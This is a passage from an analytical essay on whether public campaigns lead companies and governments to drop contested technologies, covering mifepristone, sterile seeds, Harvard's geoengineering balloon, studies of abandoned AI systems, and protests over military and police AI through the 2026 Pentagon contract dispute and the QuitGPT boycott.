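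Two days later the French health minister, Claude Évin, ordered Roussel-Uclaf to put the drug back on sale, calling it "the moral property of women". The French state owned more than a third of the company, and Évin could have let another company make the drug. Roussel-Uclaf complied, and the order protected it from its critics because it could say that it had no choice.

The French government could not make Roussel-Uclaf sell mifepristone outside France. The company introduced the drug in Britain and Sweden in the early 1990s but did not apply for approval in the United States, where Hoechst had a large business and the anti-abortion movement was strong. The US government also opposed the drug, and in 1989 it banned people from importing it for their own use. President Bill Clinton's administration instead urged the company to make it available. In 1994 Roussel-Uclaf gave the American patent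 rights, free of charge, to the Population Council, a non-profit research organisation in New York.

The Population Council licensed mifepristone to Danco Laboratories, a new company set up to sell it. Danco had trouble finding a manufacturer, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the drug until September 2000, 12 years after France did. Boycott threats probably caused part of that delay, but US politics and the difficulty of starting a drug company also contributed.

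Pressure had worked on Hoechst because opponents could boycott its many other products, but Danco sold nothing else. The campaign delayed the drug in the United States but moved it to an owner that was much harder to influence.

Opponents have since concentrated on courts, legislatures and the FDA. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had no standing to sue. Several states have continued to seek restrictions. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, estimated that pills accounted for 63% of abortions within the US health system in 2023. Most of those abortions used mifepristone.

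### Sterile seeds and modified wheat

The protests moved from medicines to food in the 1990s and soon reached Monsanto, an American company that led the market for genetically modified seeds. In March 1998 the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers who grew these crops would have to buy new seed every year. Monsanto agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land two months later and became the main target of the campaign against the technology.

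A small advocacy group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, called the sterile-seed technology "Terminator". The name spread quickly, along with the argument that sterile seeds would hurt poor farmers who save part of each harvest for planting. Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had spent decades funding crop research for poor countries, urged Monsanto to reject the technology. His criticism was harder to dismiss because he supported genetic engineering in general. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised Conway in an open letter that the company would not commercialise sterile seeds.

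Monsanto gave up little at the time by making the promise. The technology was years from the market, and Monsanto did not yet own it. It abandoned the takeover that December and bought Delta and Pine Land only in 2007. Monsanto also had a good substitute, since its patents and contracts already barred farmers from saving its seeds. In 2013 the US Supreme Court upheld its patent rights against an Indiana farmer who had replanted modified soybeans.

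Delta and Pine Land continued to work on sterile seeds after Shapiro's letter. In 2000, however, the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving such seeds even for field tests, and India and Brazil later prohibited them. By 2025 no company had sold them. This is the most lasting result of the campaigns described here, but governments reinforced Monsanto's pledge, which covered a product the company could easily do without.

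Monsanto's modified wheat was much closer to the market. The company had developed a variety that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, as its modified soybeans and maize already could. Much of the opposition came from the farmers who were supposed to buy it. The United States and Canada export a large part of their wheat, and buyers in Japan and Europe had said they would not accept modified wheat. Farmers feared losing these customers even if they planted ordinary wheat, because grain from different farms mixes in storage and transport.

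In May 2004 Monsanto shelved the project and moved its spending to maize, cotton and oilseeds, where it already had successful products. It said the wheat was less attractive than its other opportunities and pointed to a fall in the area planted with spring wheat. That explanation is plausible, but the buyers' objections were also a commercial problem, so reputation and profit are hard to separate.

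Monsanto returned to wheat in 2009, when it bought the wheat breeder WestBred. Neither Monsanto nor Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, had sold modified wheat by 2025. The first approval went to the Argentine company Bioceres, whose HB4 wheat carries a sunflower gene intended to help it tolerate drought. Argentina approved it in October 2020 but did not allow full commercial sales until Brazil, its largest wheat customer, had agreed to import it. In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture concluded that farmers could safely grow HB4 in the United States, although Bioceres still had to complete field trials there.

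Bioceres developed its wheat through separate research in Argentina, and for a different purpose than Monsanto's. The 16 years between Monsanto's retreat and the first approval therefore show how long the whole field took to reach approval, not how long one campaign delayed one product. Buyers remained the main obstacle throughout. Argentina waited for its largest customer's consent before selling the wheat, and no protest group had the power to impose that condition.

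### Harvard's solar geoengineering experiment

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. Researchers at Harvard, led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith, planned to release up to about two kilograms of material such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon 20 kilometres up. That amount was far too small to affect the climate. They would then fly the balloon back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted.

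Harvard is a university, so the rule for when companies concede applies to it only loosely. It had no sales to lose and expected no profit from the experiment, but it needed the trust of other scientists and the cooperation of whoever launched the balloon.

The first flight was planned for June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would only test the equipment and release nothing. In February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in the Nordic countries and Russia, and Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology might weaken efforts to cut emissions. In March, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the flight, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had talked with the Swedish public.

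The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Keith had moved to the University of Chicago the year before, and Keutsch said he wanted to pursue other research. The objections stopped the flight in Sweden. They explain less of the final decision three years later, since the team could have looked for another launch site.

Private companies have meanwhile begun working on solar geoengineering. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released two balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government or measuring the effects. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would ban such experiments. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. A better-funded start-up, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It says it would use them only on behalf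 of governments.

Harvard's retreat probably did not create these companies, whose founders had their own reasons to start them. But it removed a cautious public experiment from a field that less open groups were entering. Harvard had planned to publish its results and had submitted its plans to an outside committee. Make Sunsets did neither before its first launches, so the activity that followed was arguably worse by the objectors' own standards. Publicly supervised research continues, however. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments.

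### Concessions and delays compared

Sterile seeds are the only contested product in the table that stayed off the market everywhere. Most of the delays had several causes, so the last column gives the time that passed rather than the effect of the pressure alone.

| Case | Main pressure | Concession | Displacement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German genetic engineering | Local protest, Green politicians, legal objections | Hoechst, Bayer and BASF put new work abroad | United States, France, Belgium | Up to ten years for Hoechst's insulin plant |
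| Mifepristone in France | Boycott threats | Withdrawn from sale | None; the government reversed the decision | Two days |
| Mifepristone in the United States | Boycott threats, hostile government | No application; rights later given away | Danco, a new specialist company | 12 years after French approval |
| Sterile seeds | Advocacy groups, the Rockefeller Foundation | Pledge not to sell | No known sales | Still unsold in 2025 |
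| Modified wheat | Farmers and foreign buyers | Project shelved | Bioceres, with a different trait | 16 years until the first approval |
| Harvard's geoengineering experiment | Saami Council, environmental groups | Experiment cancelled | Partial: start-ups and British public research | Harvard's balloon never flew |

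## Collections of AI systems that were contested or abandoned

Researchers have also compiled collections of AI systems that people opposed or organisations abandoned. These cover many more decisions than the case histories of companies such as Hoechst and Monsanto, but in less detail. The collections suggest that technical problems end many AI projects before release, while public criticism mostly ends systems already in use.

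### Abandonment before and after release

Chappidi and Singh began with a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that describes each organisation's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 of these, either because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only modified the system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems from 2016 to 2025.

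Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 (85%) before giving them up. They dropped about 5% as proposals and another 5% during pilots.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. The 28 usable responses described only 12 abandoned systems, and the reasons for dropping them were very different. Where the paper reports two different numbers, the table gives both. A system can appear in several rows.

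| | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned systems | 91 | 12 |
| Ethical concerns contributed | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from outsiders or staff contributed | 45 or 48 | 5 or 6 |
| Legal concerns contributed | 37 or 38 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical problems contributed | 23 or 26 | 11 or 12 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise contributed | 4 | 6 |

The paper's summary of the survey covers 17 systems because it also counts five that went ahead even though respondents thought they should not have. In one of these cases, a respondent had warned about false output, but the client wanted a product that used AI.

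Feedback contributed to about half of the cases in each sample. In the database it was often a backlash on social media, criticism from civil rights groups or an investigation by journalists. In the survey it came mostly from consulting the people a system was meant for, and no respondent described a public campaign.

The samples differ mainly in how systems enter them. A system usually enters the database after someone reports harm, which rarely happens before release. Many of the survey's systems were internal tools that outsiders would never have heard of, such as one that summarised notifications for software engineers. Only one of the 12 had reached deployment.

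Each sample therefore misses much of what the other contains. The database leaves out projects that organisations dropped quietly, and journalists can seldom see the budget problems behind a public decision. The survey relied on volunteers recruited through professional networks, and 12 systems are too few to estimate how common any cause is. The 85% figure describes publicly documented controversies, and the share dropped after deployment is probably much lower among all abandoned AI systems.

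### The course of a campaign

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against automated systems, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system in at least one place. It divides a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The death phase covers what happens after an organisation abandons a system. Phases can repeat, and some campaigns skip one or more.

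Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, went through most of these phases in about a week in May 2023. NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and planned to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. An association vice-president accused her of lying but withdrew the comment when other users objected. Two days after her post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

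Campaigns take much longer when the public doesn't know a system exists. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began testing software that predicts where crimes will happen, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper. The city council banned such software in September 2020.

Johnson and colleagues found that organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that made decisions about people who might not know the systems existed. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to give up than systems that other work depended on. When a court rejected the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home care, for example, officials had no ready substitute and had to find another way to assess patients.

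Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop. Court cases and regulatory action took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on expert advice.

The new laws and policies that Johnson and colleagues found in these cases banned the use of a technology but not its development. Voluntary retreats can be just as limited. Meta took down a public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of its release, but then described the model as available to researchers.

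### How institutions push back

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines both sides of 43 disputes. It includes only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, which excludes general criticism online. It sorts the institutions' responses into six types. The counts below come from the paper's list of cases, and many institutions used more than one type of response.

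| Response | Disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | 20 | Arkansas called its home-care algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells hiring software, said that employers made the decisions |
| Deny or play down harm | 15 | The robotaxi company Cruise did not at first tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
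| Restrict who can complain, or where | 9 | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, said that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Concede a little, or delay | At least 5 | Amazon continued to monitor warehouse workers in France while appealing a €32 million fine |

An institution that firmly defends its system in public may still abandon it later. Institutions did so in nine of the 20 disputes where they defended their systems, compared with 16 of all 43 disputes. This does not mean that defending a system makes an institution more likely to give it up, because many of the disputes in which companies denied responsibility were lawsuits over compensation, where abandonment was not the main demand.

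### Why some disputes end quickly

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected the outcomes:

- how easily people can trace a concrete harm to a particular institution
- whether critics form a visible coalition
- what compliance would cost the institution, including whether it has an alternative
- whether a court or regulator can enforce a decision
- how critics frame their demand

Several of these factors favoured the students in the dispute over A-levels, the exams that decide university places for many British students. The authorities cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to adjust teachers' proposed grades. In August the algorithm lowered nearly 40% of them, and students at state schools suffered disproportionately. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable".

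Students protested in the streets and threatened legal action, and within days the government restored the teachers' grades. Each affected student could point to a particular grade, and everyone knew who was responsible for it. The government could also drop the algorithm and still give every student a result, because it had the teachers' grades to use instead. This was one of the few cases in which an institution reversed all the decisions an algorithm had already made.

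In São Paulo, critics of facial recognition on the metro had much less success. Consumer groups challenged the system in 2022, and a judge suspended it. That October, another court overturned the suspension, citing an exemption for public security in Brazil's data protection law. The authorities argued that the system was necessary for safety and that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it, because they had already paid for much of it. Most of the harm that critics feared, such as surveillance and mistaken identification, had not yet happened. Pi and colleagues list the dispute as unresolved.

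They see the same obstacles in the protest over Google's cloud contract with Israel and in the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. They say the critics were visible and organised, but the harm was hard to pin down and the demand threatened something the institution considered essential.

Three other disputes in the collection ended as quickly as the one over A-levels. One was over Tessa, another over an algorithm that left most of Stanford's junior doctors out of the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations, and the third over Lee-Luda, a South Korean chatbot that produced hate speech. In all three, the harm was immediate and the alternative was easy to adopt.

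Pi and colleagues also argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so a strong coalition cannot replace legal enforcement. That seems too strong as a general rule, because all four quick disputes ended without a court order. Enforcement matters more when an institution wants to keep its system. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its care-budget formula, but a court found the state in contempt in 2025 for failing to do so, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

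### How abandoned systems return

Johnson and colleagues use the word "reincarnation" for systems that reappear in another form. Their main example is PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software to the Los Angeles police for about nine years. Public records showed that after some US cities had dropped PredPol, it still had contracts, many previously undisclosed, with dozens of others. After losing Los Angeles, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, bought some of Geolitica's technology, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software.

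The Los Angeles police made a real concession, but they were only a customer. The software's developer lost one contract and could still sell it elsewhere. Critics of a widely sold system may therefore have to win the same argument in many cities, while a successful campaign against the developer would affect every buyer at once.

A banned system can also come back into use in the same place. In 2020, New York's police barred their officers from using Clearview AI. In 2024, a fire marshal secretly ran a Clearview search for the police to identify a protester, and a judge dismissed the resulting case the following year. In March 2024, San Francisco voters weakened the city's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies, allowing the police to adopt new surveillance tools up to a year before seeking approval.

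Some systems return with changes that address part of the criticism. Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda in January 2021, published an ethics checklist and released a new version in 2022. Both collections list Lee-Luda as abandoned. Its return was a defeat for critics who objected to the chatbot's existence, but not necessarily for those who objected only to its faults.

Systems that organisations drop for practical reasons can return too. Several practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey expected to revisit their projects if they had more time or staff. The database sample excludes systems that the researchers found had returned, but the 91 systems in it may still come back.

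### Whether pressure caused the outcomes

The proportion of systems that organisations abandoned varies widely between the collections, mostly because of how the researchers chose their cases:

| Collection | Cases | Abandoned | How cases got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappidi and Singh's database | 2,109 | 4% | Someone reported an incident or controversy |
| Pi and colleagues | 43 | 37% | People made specific demands of an institution |
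| Johnson and colleagues | 40 | 60% | Critics called for abandonment, or it had already happened |

These percentages do not measure how often campaigns succeed. Many of the 2,109 incidents never led to a demand to abandon a system. The two smaller collections over-represent well-documented cases, and the researchers stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. This is a reasonable way to find out what can happen, but not how often. At least 16 of Pi and colleagues' 43 disputes also appear in Johnson and colleagues' list, so the two collections are not independent evidence for the same conclusion.

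A bigger problem is that no collection includes a comparison group of similar systems that faced no campaign. Some of the systems in the collections would have failed without one. Johnson and colleagues had only public sources and suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts influenced some decisions without anyone saying so.

Timing provides better evidence in a few cases. Oregon had spent four years piloting software that scored the risk of child abuse. It decided to stop about two weeks after the Associated Press published an article about such tools, and after a US senator asked about racial bias. It is hard to believe the state would have chosen the same moment without the article. The evidence is similarly strong for Tessa and the A-level algorithm. In these cases, publicity very probably changed at least the date of the decision, though the systems might have been dropped within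 a year anyway.

Even a well-supported case may be weak evidence about AI companies. Public bodies used or planned to use about two thirds of the systems in Johnson and colleagues' list. A government answers to voters and earns no profit from an algorithm, so it may give one up more easily than a company whose business depends on it. But a government can also claim exemptions that a company could not, as the authorities in São Paulo did.

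Apple's photo scanner is probably the closest example of a technology company giving up a planned feature. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on users' devices for images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to its iCloud service. Privacy groups and security experts objected, and Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. Apple had not yet released the scanner and did not need it to sell phones.

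Few of the cases concern general-purpose AI. In Pi and colleagues' collection, three disputes were about the data that developers use to train their models, and two were attempts to halt or pause development. Anthropic settled one of the data disputes by agreeing to pay authors at least $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of books. Pi and colleagues record no substantive concession in either attempt to halt or pause development. Johnson and colleagues warn that their six phases may not fit generative or multi-purpose systems.

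### Whether incidents change what companies disclose

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with the financial filings of companies that provided or used the systems. It did not choose cases by their outcome. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements.

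The researchers sorted both the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, such as discrimination and security flaws. AI models did most of the sorting, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event.

In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Companies that had not disclosed the risk beforehand added it afterwards only 9% of the time, although a new sentence in a report is one of the smallest concessions a company can make. Only about 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported 1.7% of the incidents.

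Companies disclosed more over time. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of many risks rose at the same time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that companies were reacting more to general attention to AI than to their own failures.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false output, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. If so, critics face particular difficulty with harms spread thinly across the public, because no single victim can easily sue or demand compensation.

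Filings are an imperfect measure of how companies respond. One incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, and a company can change a product without mentioning it in a report. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after the 2023 accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to disclosure. They also did not record whether anyone campaigned over an incident, so they cannot separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of the incident.

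The sample also excludes companies that did not file with the commission, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

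## Protest over military and surveillance AI, 2018 to 2026

Disputes over military and police work show more clearly than these collections do how a large AI company treats a contract it wants to keep. They involve Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the earliest began in 2018, long enough ago to see which concessions lasted. Protesters usually asked a company to refuse a customer or a use (the third level on the scale of outcomes) rather than stop developing AI.

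### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. That September, Google signed a contract to help, but most of its staff learned of the work only in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. About a dozen employees resigned.

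Google gave way in stages. Fortune (2018) reported that in April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more such work until it had them. On June 1 Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract. But work on Maven continued until March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Google finished the contract it had and declined the next one, although Pi and colleagues write that the protest "halted" its Maven contracts.

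Google published its AI Principles a week later. Kelleher (2018) reported that they ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance, but the company said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had wanted a ban on all warfare technology, so this was a partial concession.

Protest is the most likely reason for Google's retreat. No court or regulator had intervened, the technology had not failed, and managers had hoped for more of the same work. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also attributes the decision to the internal protest. According to internal emails, the contract was initially worth $15 million and could grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2% of the roughly $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had in 2018. Losing valued researchers could have cost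 the company more. The retreat is what the rule for conceding predicts for a diversified company.

Google gave up a bigger opportunity that October, when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Many observers expected Amazon to win anyway, so Google may have lost very little by following its principles.

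### Maven after Google

Palantir, a data analysis company that openly seeks military work, took over a central role in Maven. By 2025 its contract for the system was worth up to about $1.3 billion. In November 2026 Newsweek reported that Maven had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

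In the displacement formula's terms, other companies replaced everything Google withdrew, and the project grew far beyond its 2018 size. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, since few companies were as good at image recognition, but nobody has measured the delay.

Google also returned to military work. In 2022 it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Its leaders cited global competition in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

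The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, longer than most follow-up periods in the statistical studies of boycotts. A researcher who checked in 2020 would have counted the Maven protest as a lasting success for Google employees, though not for opponents of military AI in general. The pledge was easy to reverse because Google had written it and needed nobody else's consent to delete it.

### Project Nimbus and contracts that bar withdrawal

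In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. That October several hundred of their employees published an anonymous letter calling on the companies to withdraw. The employees feared that Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. Google has said that the contract covers ordinary government work and isn't aimed at weapons or intelligence services.

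Israel had prepared for such a protest. A lawyer for its finance ministry said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from shutting down services in response to boycott pressure or refusing to serve particular government agencies. According to a 2025 Guardian investigation, the companies also agreed not to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaks their normal terms.

These clauses make it harder for Google to concede. It could leave Maven by letting an 18-month contract expire, but to leave Nimbus early it would have to break a contract with an initial term of seven years and probably pay damages. The company can also tell its critics that it has no choice, as Roussel-Uclaf could after the French government ordered it to sell mifepristone. Employees kept protesting, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at two of its offices. The contract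 continued. A campaign against such a contract has its best chance before the company signs it, when employees may not know it exists.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting about the company's work for the Israeli military for more than a year. In September Microsoft said its own review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off the unit's access to some services.

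The decision left most of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military in place. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to store it with Amazon. Microsoft's terms allowed it to make a concession, but could not prevent the unit from finding another supplier.

### The 2020 retreats from police facial recognition

Criticism of facial recognition began with its accuracy. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019 and added two companies that the first study had not named.

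| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first study had improved their products within about a year, while the two it had not named had error rates close to those in the original results. This is unusually good evidence that public criticism changed an AI product, because it allows a comparison with companies that had not faced the same criticism. But the named companies responded by making their systems more accurate, which also made them easier to sell and did not address objections to police surveillance itself.

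Those critics made little progress until 2020. In 2019, only about 2% of votes at Amazon's annual meeting supported a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments. A police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Protests followed, and within three weeks three companies announced that they were pulling back from facial recognition.

| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What happened later |
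|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition | Agreed in 2023 to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Paused police use of its face-matching software for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Refused to sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it | Congress passed no such law; in 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition |

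IBM's case shows how much can depend on the wording of a company's announcement. IBM said the British system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance, and so did not conflict with what it announced in 2020. Civil liberties groups disagreed. A US Justice Department list published in 2024 included an FBI project that used Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis product. Amazon said its pause still applied, since Rekognition has many functions besides matching faces.

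Microsoft and Amazon have kept their main commitments for more than six years, but doing so cost them little revenue, because police facial recognition was a very small business for all three companies. Microsoft said it had no US police customers for the technology when it announced its policy, and Amazon had only a few known ones.

Police departments had mostly bought from companies other than the ones that withdrew, so most of their purchasing did not have to shift to new suppliers. The Japanese company NEC and the French company Idemia were established suppliers, and Clearview AI, which searched billions of photographs it had collected from the internet, was growing quickly. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that US police had used it for nearly a million searches.

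Clearview is also much harder to influence. It depends on police and other government customers, sells little besides facial recognition, and has no popular consumer products to boycott. Pi and colleagues note that it has not paid fines imposed under European data protection law, because it has no offices or assets in the European Union. The 2020 campaign therefore succeeded against the companies most concerned about their public image, which were also the least important in the market.

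### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

Anthropic was already working for the military when the 2026 dispute began. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses government records to describe close relationships between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

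In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said he shared Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher said publicly he did not think the deal was worth it.

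OpenAI defended the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would enforce them by running its models only in the cloud, controlling their safety systems and keeping its own engineers involved. The contract still allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes".

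Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed. He wrote in a memo that the company had been trying to calm the dispute but the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

### Pledges, uninstalls and users

The boycott campaign QuitGPT began in January 2026, before the Pentagon deal, and had other grievances too, such as US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports the organisers' claim of 700,000 pledges, which rose to 2.5 million after the deal. Making a pledge takes almost no effort, and outsiders can't check whether the person ever used ChatGPT or stopped. Even if every pledge came from an active user, 2.5 million would be about 0.3% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

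The best-known measure of actual behaviour comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates mobile app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28 from the day before. That figure compares two single days, but over the four days from February 28 to March 3, uninstalls still averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

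Few users uninstall an app on any given day, however, so a large percentage increase in uninstalls can represent a small share of users. Daily US users of ChatGPT's app fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%. Part of the weekend drop may be because people use ChatGPT less when they are not working or studying.

| Period | Measure of ChatGPT's use or income | Result |
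|---|---|---|
| February 28 | US uninstalls, compared with the day before | Up 295% |
| February 28 to March 3 | Average US uninstalls, compared with the previous 30 days | Up 200% |
| Around March 1 | US daily app users, compared with the previous week | Down 2% |
| March | Uninstalls, compared with a year earlier | Up 413% |
| April | Uninstalls, compared with a year earlier | Up 132% |
| February to December | Weekly users | From 900 million to more than 1.2 billion |
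| March to August | OpenAI's annualised revenue | From about $24 billion to more than $40 billion |

The uninstall figures for March and April also need adjusting for growth, since an app with more users will normally have more uninstalls. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that monthly users in April were 78% above a year earlier. If the uninstall and user figures cover the same users, the uninstall rate per user was about 30% higher than in April 2025. User growth had slowed from 168% in January, but ChatGPT was still gaining users.

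Competition explains at least some of this slowdown. ChatGPT's share of US chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok gained share over the same period. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* later linked a record low in ChatGPT's share of website referrals to QuitGPT, but a share that was already falling will often reach a record low anyway.

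The boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's later results. In February the company reported 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. In December it told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the weekly count may include some people more than once, but a similar problem would affect both dates. Annualized revenue also passed $40 billion, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

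OpenAI might have grown even faster without the boycott, but the loss was probably small. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagines 10 million people leaving, 5% of them paying subscribers. That would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

Anthropic's gains are easier to see. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large, so a shift of users that was barely noticeable at OpenAI could mean a large gain for Anthropic. Claude's growth also gave other developers some evidence that refusing a contract can attract customers.

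### What the amended contract changed

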